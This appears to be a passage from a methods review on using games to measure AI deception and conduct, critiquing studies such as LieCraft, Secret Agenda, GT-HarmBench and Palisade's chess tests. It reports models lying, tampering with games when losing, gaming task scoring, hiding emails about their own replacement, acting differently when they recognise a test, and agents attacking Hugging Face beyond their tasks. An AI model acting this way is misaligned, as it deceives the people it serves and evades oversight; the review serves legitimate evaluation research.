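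### LieCraft: letting players choose a side

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets the players of a hidden-role game choose their own side. A game has five players and three missions. At the start of each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector, and the defectors learn who chose what. The players then pass around a hand of cards, and each secretly plays one that may help or harm the mission. After talking, they vote on whether to continue, for up to five rounds. Finally, the cooperators vote on whom to accuse. Defectors earn a bonus for sabotage if the cooperators don't catch any of them. Harmful cards don't prove that anyone defected, because even five cooperators who play well will play three of them by bad luck in about 9% of missions.

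The same rules appear under ten themes, including a fantasy quest, a hospital, an insurer that can deny valid claims, and a police force whose members can abuse their authority. The researchers ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models, and each model played at least 30 games per theme. The table shows how often each model chose to cooperate and its TrueSkill rating.

| Model | All themes | Fantasy | Policing | Rating |
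|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 76% | 100% | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 89% | 84% | 94% | 25.9 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 71% | 86% | 29.4 |
| o4-mini | 78% | 43% | 89% | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 78% | 12% | 87% | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 76% | 80% | 82% | 23.2 |
| Qwen3 | 73% | 57% | 98% | 25.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 92% | 91% | 25.1 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen | 72% | 54% | 70% | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 69% | 57% | 69% | 25.7 |
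| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 85% | 12% | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 13% | 22% | 21.8 |

A game's story can affect cooperation as much as the choice of model does. Gemma 3 27B cooperated in every insurance mission but in only 12% of policing missions, so its behavior in both differed widely from its 53% average. Olson and colleagues worry about the "magic circle", game designers' term for a space in which players suspend ordinary social rules. Nine of the 12 models did cooperate less in the fantasy theme than on average, but the other three cooperated more.

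The average also includes a theme about a criminal gang, in which the sides seem to be reversed. The defectors work with undercover police, so defecting may be the more ethical choice. Leaving out this theme raises Llama 3.3's average from 76% to 81%.

LieCraft meets the first two conditions well, since players can do well as cooperators and nobody tells them to defect. The gain from defecting is less clear. The designers set the rewards so that a lone defector should expect 3 to 10 more points than a cooperator under idealised play. In practice, defectors beat the cooperators only about 20% to 45% of the time, depending on the model, and the two models that defected most have the lowest ratings. Some models may have misjudged the odds. Most of the open models hardly changed their choices when the researchers multiplied all the rewards by ten, but this doesn't change which side earns more.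 A version in which defecting gains nothing would be more informative.

LieCraft scores detection separately. If d of the other four players are defectors, a correct accusation earns 4/d points and a false one loses 1 + d/4 points. With one defector, accusing someone at random averages about 0.06 points. The models averaged roughly 1.1 to 1.7. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most successful defector. Overall, models that accused more accurately also tended to succeed more often as defectors.

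Claude's result as a defector depends on very few missions. If it played each theme equally often, over 90% of its defections came from the fantasy and criminal themes. Its skill at deceiving in the more realistic stories is therefore almost unknown.

Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models were willing to "outright lie", but their breakdown gives little support for this. They used GPT-4o to classify the defectors' successful deceptions. Direct falsehoods made up 9% of these for DeepSeek-Qwen, 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and none for the other ten models, which mostly influenced the discussion or shifted blame. Including failed lies might change these figures.

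### Secret Agenda: one scripted decision

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reduces a hidden-role game to a single decision. It adapts Secret Hitler, a board game in which the fascist side can win by getting its secret leader elected. Each model reads an invented transcript of five rounds and is told that it is the secret leader. In round six, the other players have nominated it, and two of them demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. One says that silence will count as an admission.

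All 38 models lied at least once. DeLeeuw and colleagues report a rate of 100% for the frontier models of the time, while Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials. The "at least once" threshold is easy to meet, since a model that lies in a fifth of trials has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and some records were lost when a hosting service closed.

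The test is a poor measure of a model's propensity to lie. The prompt tells the model to play "ruthlessly" and care only about winning. It mentions a law against lying but says it is unenforced. The honest answer probably loses the election, and the test has no comparison case where lying gains the model nothing. Asking the same question after the vote would provide one.

Some of the false answers may also be mistakes. The prompt includes a sample turn with the line "You are Player C, a Liberal" before it assigns the role of Fascist Leader, and a weak model could have confused the sample role with its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not make this mistake in at least one case, because it wrote in its reasoning that it was the Fascist Leader and that nobody could check its answer. In a variant with teams called Truthers and Liars, DeLeeuw and colleagues count one model's claim to be a Liar as an admission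 and another's as a lie. Unless the roles differed between those trials, one label must be wrong.

A scripted moment gives the tester a lot of control. Every model faces the same accusation after the same events, the answer is easy to label, and a trial needs only one reply. But the model didn't make the earlier speeches attributed to it in the transcript, it had no chance to avoid the confrontation, and the other players can't react to what it says. A compromise would be to replay a saved moment from a game that the model really played, as Duffy and colleagues did in Diplomacy.

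The researchers also tested whether sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of automatically labeled "features", could help detect the lies. In Gemma 2, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were mostly inactive during the lies, and only one, about secrecy, responded reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning more than 100 deception-related features up or down never stopped the lying. Turning down a feature about bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method could control some topics.

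The features' labels may be wrong, or the features may respond to text about deception without helping to produce it. DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success in an insider-trading test, where overall patterns of unlabelled features separated answers that went along with illegal trades from refusals. But some of the most useful features concerned securities regulation and trade execution, so the patterns may reflect what the answers discussed rather than whether they were dishonest.

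### Breaking the rules

Cheating differs from bluffing because the other players haven't agreed to it. TIME reported in February 2025 that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had tested seven models at chess against a much stronger program. Some tampered with the game when they were losing. The slightly older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers prompted them. Fortune (2025) reported that o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 were quick to cheat.

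The choice of opponent makes this conduct harder to interpret. A model that has to beat an unbeatable program can't win honestly, and it may conclude that the task is really about finding another way. CheatBench, a later test by Phan and colleagues, is the closest thing to a repeat of the study. It reduces this problem by starting the model in a favourable position against another language model, but it also changes the opportunity to cheat, so its rates don't confirm or refute Palisade's.

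*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) followed up outside games by studying how models exploit flaws in the way a task scores them. Every model tested did so in most of the eight settings. One of the paper's controls would also suit games. A model sorts a user's emails, including one that recommends replacing either the model itself or the user's assistant for the chat program Slack. A model that hides both versions equally often may just consider them unimportant. If it hides the one about its own replacement more often, the difference measures the effect of its own stake in the outcome.

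Explicitly forbidding the exploit, or letting the model give up, substantially reduced use of the exploit but didn't eliminate it. Someone testing a chess model could tell it that tampering is forbidden and also let it resign. Any tampering after that couldn't be explained by the lack of a rule against it.

### Recognising a test, and reluctance to lie

A model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. Researchers disagree about how much this recognition changes behavior. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one group added or removed reasoning about being tested, which changed how often models acted covertly.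 Another group found at most small effects on the answers of open models.

Casey and colleagues argue that models would deceive less if they recognised they were being tested, so the deception rates they report are probably too low. They also acknowledge that a model may take deception less seriously because it is in a game, which would push the rates up. A model can tell that it is playing a game even if it doesn't know that its honesty is being scored. Testers should therefore vary how game-like and how test-like the setting seems, separately if possible. Asking a model whether it suspects a test is not enough, because it may recognise one without mentioning it.

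Honesty training can also distort scores by making a model bad at playing a liar. To make Qwen3.6-27B more honest, Casey and colleagues adjusted its internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, and separately tested a version with additional honesty training. Deception fell from 86% of runs to 0% with the strongest adjustment and to 6% with the training. The model also ended up alone with food less often, falling from 80% of runs to 27% with the adjustment and 37% with the training. Part of this drop is probably because its opponents believed most of its warnings and could act on them faster than it could. A ranking by points would still make the honest versions look like weaker players.

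A model that lies poorly in an assigned role may therefore be either unable or unwilling to lie. Unwillingness doesn't always mean inability, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely defected in LieCraft but did well when it did. Olson and colleagues also tested open models after removing their tendency to refuse requests. The Gemma and DeepSeek versions defected much more often, but the altered models were worse at achieving their goals, so the change revealed no hidden skill. A simpler check is to tell the model that every player has agreed to lying and see whether its score rises.

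### Innocent explanations and controls

| Conduct | Innocent explanation | Control that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in a hidden-role game | The assigned role requires it | Let players choose a side, and make sure that the honest side can win |
| Gives a false answer about its role | It misread the prompt | Ask it privately for its role just before it speaks |
| Announces one move and plays another | It mixed up the options | Set the payoffs to zero, or deliver the message too late to matter |
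| Keeps a danger to itself | It took "secret" as an order | State that sharing is allowed |
| Chooses the treacherous side | It liked the story or the name of the side | Use neutral names, swap their order, and add a version in which both sides pay the same |
| Tampers with the game | It thought that any way of winning was allowed | Forbid tampering, offer resignation, and start from a position it can win |

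## Testing whether results carry over to conduct outside the game

Even with these controls, a tester knows only how a model behaved in one game. Predicting how it will behave elsewhere requires more evidence, with the amount depending on how different the setting is from the game.

| The result should also hold for | Evidence needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh deals of the same game | New random seeds and enough matches to outweigh luck | Common |
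| New games | Predictions made before anyone plays them | Strong for playing strength, mostly negative for conduct |
| Real situations described in words | The same models in a bare game and in a realistic story | Large differences between the two |
| Agents that do real work | The same models in games and in agent tasks, then records of real use | One large study, of performance in simulated work |

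### Fresh deals and new games

Testing on fresh deals is the easiest step, but luck can still be mistaken for a trait. When Shadarevian and colleagues measured how much models' relative strengths changed from one betting game to another, about half of the apparent change was noise. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a benchmark built on a new strategy game called hexfolk, follows a good routine of registering expectations in advance, swapping seats, and using a reserved set of seeds only once. A tester who keeps adjusting a prompt on the same seeds may end up with one that suits only those deals.

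Shadarevian and colleagues also tested whether their ranking from 50 betting games held in three sets of new games, with ten models in each:

| New games | Rank correlation with the original ranking |
|---|---|
| Ten fresh betting games from the same generator | 0.96 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.99) |
| Ten generated card games without betting | 0.83 (0.65 to 0.95) |
| Six other games, pooled | 0.95 |

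They fixed their predictions for the new betting games before any model played. The six other games were three card games, a board game with hidden areas, a repeated market and a contract negotiation. Taken individually, the rankings in these six games had correlations of only 0.66 to 0.88 with the original ranking. Claude Fable 5.1, fifth of the ten models in the original games, came first in the board game but between sixth and eighth in the three card games. A prediction of how a model will do in one particular setting is therefore likely to be less accurate than the pooled figure suggests.

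A ranking could also carry over simply because some models are better at everything. To check this, the researchers used LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers, as a measure of general capability. They then calculated a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two rankings agree beyond what a third can explain. If B is the original betting games, N the new games and L the LMArena leaderboard, it is

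r(B, N given L) = (r_BN − r_BL · r_NL) / √((1 − r_BL²)(1 − r_NL²)).

Across the ten models, scores in the original and new games have a correlation (r_BN) of 0.95. The published scores give a correlation of 0.72 between LMArena and each set of games. Controlling for LMArena, the correlation between the two sets of games is (0.95 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.90, where 0.52 is 0.72 squared. The original games therefore predicted success in the new ones much better than LMArena did.

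With only ten models, the 95% interval for this figure is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00. Much of the result depends on two of them. LMArena ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first of the ten and GPT-6 Astra fifth, while both sets of games rank them the other way round. Without them, the partial correlation falls to about 0.69, which can't be distinguished from zero with eight models. The researchers calculated the 0.90 after their planned test, which used only three of the six games and gave 0.98 (0.76 to 1.00).

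All the new games run on the same engine as the original ones, so they may share features that games built by other people would lack. They also measure strength rather than conduct. This matters because, in the negotiation, the original ranking predicted a model's own earnings (correlation 0.82) better than the joint value of the deals (0.54). Training a small model on Hanabi also made it better at group guessing, but that too is evidence about skill.

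Conduct seems to carry over less well. These are the shares of public announcements that each model broke in *When Agents Lie*:

| Model | Lowest rate in any game | Highest rate in any game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

Two models can break their announcements about as often in the same game and still behave in opposite ways. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick both broke more than 96% of their announcements. Llama announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off, while GPT-5.2 kept ordering the expensive meal. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of this game but only 6% in the second, so a one-round test would have been misleading. A score that counts only the broken promises that harm others might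 better predict conduct outside the game, but testers would have to check that too.

### GT-HarmBench: from payoffs to stories

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) put simple games into realistic stories about AI risks. They started with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository. GPT-5.1 picked out the entries that involve several actors whose choices affect one another, matched each to one or more of six two-player games, and wrote a scenario for every match. It then rated the scenarios for realism and correct structure, and 1,535 passed. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

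The researchers paired each of 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, with a copy of itself. They counted how often the pair's choices produced the highest combined payoff.

| Game | All models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% | 98% | 2% |
| Battle of the Sexes (match, but each side prefers a different option) | 47% | 68% | 50% |
| Stag Hunt | 57% | 70% | 20% |
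| Chicken (each side wants the other to yield, and disaster follows if neither does) | 77% | 92% | 54% |
| Coordination (match on either option) | 80% | 91% | 88% |
| No Conflict | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All scenarios | 61% | 87% | 35% |

Cobben and colleagues describe the other 39% of cases as failures to choose socially beneficial actions, but not all of these reflect bad intentions. In Battle of the Sexes, two players who choose at random match half the time, and two well-meaning players who can't communicate may do no better. Battle of the Sexes and Coordination together account for nearly a fifth of the failures. The Prisoner's Dilemma results are better evidence of a model's willingness to give something up.

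The most useful result for judging transfer comes from presenting the same games in different ways. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of choices with the best total payoff by 10.6 percentage points on average in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. When given only the payoffs, models defected in about 91% of Prisoner's Dilemma choices. Most models thus look selfish in the bare game, although some of them cooperate almost every time in the stories. A tester who used only the bare game would probably miss much of the difference between models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

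GPT-5.1 was used to choose the games and to write and filter the scenarios, and it was also tested on them, so the benchmark may reflect how that model portrays realistic dilemmas. Two people independently sorted 30 scenarios by game and agreed on 26. This suggests that readers can recognise the game behind a scenario, but it doesn't test whether real decisions resemble the scenarios. Randomising the order of the options in the Coordination games lowered success by 10.5 points, so some of the apparent coordination came from choosing whichever option was listed first.

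GT-HarmBench connects games to real conduct because the payoffs have a known structure, but the model has to find it in a story about weapons, elections or medicine. The stories also mention people outside the game who could be harmed. However, the model makes only one choice between two options, and nothing happens afterwards. An adviser to a minister, for example, can't verify what a rival is doing, propose an inspection or ask for more time. Cobben and colleagues also chose only games in which both sides have the same options and payoffs, which makes the results easier to interpret but leaves out differences in power, such as those between a regulator and a company.

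### The same models in games and at work

The most direct test of transfer is to give the same models both a game and a work task. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) did this with 41 open-weight models, from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models first played six economic games. Teams of agents then analysed synthetic scientific data and wrote a report together while drawing on a shared budget. Another language model scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness, each from 0 to 1.

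The next table shows how much these scores change when each behavior in the games rises by one standard deviation, with the other games, general benchmarks and model size held fixed.

| Behavior in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort when the weakest effort sets everyone's reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| More given to the group in a public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
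| More taken from a common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| More taken from the pool when players can punish one another | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| More taken from a shared pool to improve one's own work (the "O-Ring" game) | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model's cooperative profile predicts how well its team performs. But generous players in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports, so the table doesn't show that cooperative models do better in general. The two large figures for quality, +0.651 and −0.520, are also suspicious. They are for two measures of nearly the same behavior, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would gain only 0.13. When two predictors are closely related, a regression can give them large opposite effects that mean little separately.

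Only the O-Ring game points the same way for all three scores, but its meaning is unclear. Each of ten players, in two groups of five, takes up to 10 tokens from a pool of 200. The tokens a player takes determine the quality of that player's work, and a group's output depends on the product of its members' qualities:

output = 1000 × (share of the pool left) × (w₁/10) × … × (w₅/10),

where w is the number of tokens each member takes. Both groups need an output of at least 50 for anyone to receive the reward. If everyone takes five tokens, the output is about 23 and both groups fail. If everyone takes six, it is about 54 and both succeed. Taking less therefore helps the others only up to a point, and below that point it makes everyone fail. Kumar and colleagues sometimes describe taking tokens as greed and sometimes as withdrawing from the team, although under the rules it is also how a player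 contributes.

The study's margins of error are probably too narrow as well. It has 3,473 rows of data, one for each combination of model and working conditions, but each model's game scores are the same in all its rows, so there are effectively only 41 cases from which to learn about the games. The printed equation also doesn't account for other differences between models that persist across their rows. If those differences gave rows from the same model a leftover correlation of just 0.1, then with about 85 rows per model, the margins would be roughly three times as wide. The link between effort and accuracy could then easily be due to chance, while the link between O-Ring and completeness would remain.

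One experiment tested whether the effect of an intervention, and not only a score, carries over outside the game. Prompting models to think about what others believe and intend moved their play closer to what was best for the group. In the scientific work, the same prompting made reports slightly more complete but had no clear effect on their accuracy or quality.

The outcomes in this study measure performance. A model that took more than its share of the budget or hid a mistake from the next team could still produce a good report. Kumar and colleagues claim only that cooperative tendencies are associated with better work, not that they cause it.

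Other comparisons between games and outside tasks also measure skill. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) reports that scores in interactive puzzle worlds had a rank correlation of 0.89 with a test of fixing software and 0.26 with a mathematics competition. *CivWorldBench* (2026) found that models that forecast events well in a simulated civilisation also tended to forecast real events well. Small samples are a common problem. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) compared game scores with 20 benchmarks using only eight models. With that many benchmarks, about one should appear significantly related to any given game by chance.

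Even an agent task differs from deployment. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), which examines tests of agents that buy and sell, warns that a simulated economy partly creates the behavior that researchers attribute to the agent. For example, if simulated sellers always accept the first offer, a buying agent may look like a skilled negotiator.

### What a board game leaves out

Economists face a similar problem when they use games to study people. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) lists external validity among the limits of its two games and notes that such games are sensitive to design details. Games with a fixed list of legal moves also can't record what agents would do if they were free to act outside it, which is probably their most important omission as tests of AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on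 a hacking test communicated with one another and attacked the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

Goals are also much clearer in a game. The rules of chess define winning, but an agent told to "get the supplier to agree by Friday" has to work out whether its employer would accept a bluff about a rival offer. A model that follows clear rules perfectly may still misjudge what its employer would accept. Testers can partly recreate this ambiguity by giving a player an instruction that conflicts with the spirit of the game, but people must then decide which interpretations are reasonable.

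Most games are short and have no lasting consequences, whereas an agent that works for days can build on an early mistake, lose track of an instruction or gradually gain access to more systems. Longer games would test some of this, and the changes between rounds in *When Agents Lie* show that length matters. Real stakes are harder to add. A prompt can say that a wrong move will kill people, but the model may not believe it, and if it does, it might take a later, true warning less seriously.

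Finally, a game usually leaves out people who never agreed to take part, such as a customer who receives a misleading email or someone whose data an agent uses to help its client. Designers could test whether players consider such people by adding an outsider whom a profitable move harms, although that outsider would still exist only in the prompt.

### What a narrow test can still do

These omissions limit what a good score can show, but one clear failure can be enough to refute some claims. If a developer says that its model never misleads anyone without being told to, a single well-controlled game in which it does this disproves the claim. Likewise, a model that passes tests of the rules and has ample time to reason, but still can't identify a profitable bluff in a three-card game, doesn't have a general ability to play games of hidden information well.

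Games also help researchers isolate causes. In GT-HarmBench, Cobben and colleagues made one change at a time to the same scenarios. Adding a passage about a trusted mediator who recommends a choice to each side raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. In Chicken, models that read a promise from the other party to yield often refused to yield themselves. Disasters rose from 6% of cases to 38% when the promise was a binding contract and to 26% when it was an ordinary message. This would be hard to learn from deployed agents, because an organisation that introduces contracts usually changes other things too.

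Games are also quicker to run. Kumar and colleagues ran all six economic games in a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one run of the scientific work. A game that exposes a serious fault can therefore make a longer test unnecessary or prevent the model from being deployed. A good result is less useful because the model may still fail for reasons that the game leaves out.

### A study that would settle predictive value

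None of this shows whether a score for behavior in a game predicts behavior at work. A study could test this for one kind of behavior, such as withholding a warning from someone who needs it.

The game score could come from Casey and colleagues' four-room game, which separates models well, even those from the same company. The score would be the difference between a model's rate of deception in the original game and its rate in a version with a fourth food room, where the model loses nothing by giving a warning.

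Researchers could measure conduct outside the game by having each model work as an agent in a simulated company. While preparing an order, the agent discovers that a part has a safety fault. Another team is about to use the same part, and warning that team would delay the agent's own project. The message log would show whether the agent warned the other team, so no one would have to judge the agent's tone. The agent should have email, files and other ordinary tools so that it can choose how to warn people or avoid doing so. The researchers who build this task shouldn't know the models' game scores.

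A game is worth using only if it predicts conduct outside the game better than a simpler test does. General capability scores are an obvious baseline but may be too easy to beat, since *APTBench* (2025) found that scores on common tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics correlated weakly, and mostly negatively, with scores on agent tasks. The study should therefore include a stronger baseline, such as a few written questions in which an employee discovers a fault and has to decide whether to report it. The game and the questions should cost about the same to run.

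The number of models matters more than the number of runs per model. Repeating the game makes each model's score more precise but doesn't add another case. If r is the partial correlation between the game score and the outside outcome, and k is the number of rival predictors held fixed, an 80% chance of detecting the relationship requires about

n = (2.8 / z)² + 3 + k, where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

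| Partial correlation | Models needed with one rival predictor |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 86 |

A study with ten models, the number in GENSTRAT's transfer tests, would reliably detect only a partial correlation of about 0.8 or more. With 41 models, as in the study by Kumar and colleagues, the smallest detectable correlation would be about 0.43. These figures assume that the models are independent, which they aren't if many are versions of one another. A study with five versions of each of eight models has 40 scores but may provide little more information than a study with eight models.

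Studying real deployment would require much more data. If an agent withholds an important warning once in 1,000 tasks, researchers would have to examine about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of finding even one case, and many more to compare models. It makes sense to start with the simulated company and examine records of real use only for the models whose predicted rates differ most.

The researchers should publish their prediction formula before testing the last group of models, which should come from developers that didn't supply any of the earlier ones. They can then compare the errors of predictions made from the game, from the written questions and from both together. Testers have a reason to use the game for screening if adding it to the written questions clearly reduces the errors, but not if the questions predict just as well on their own.
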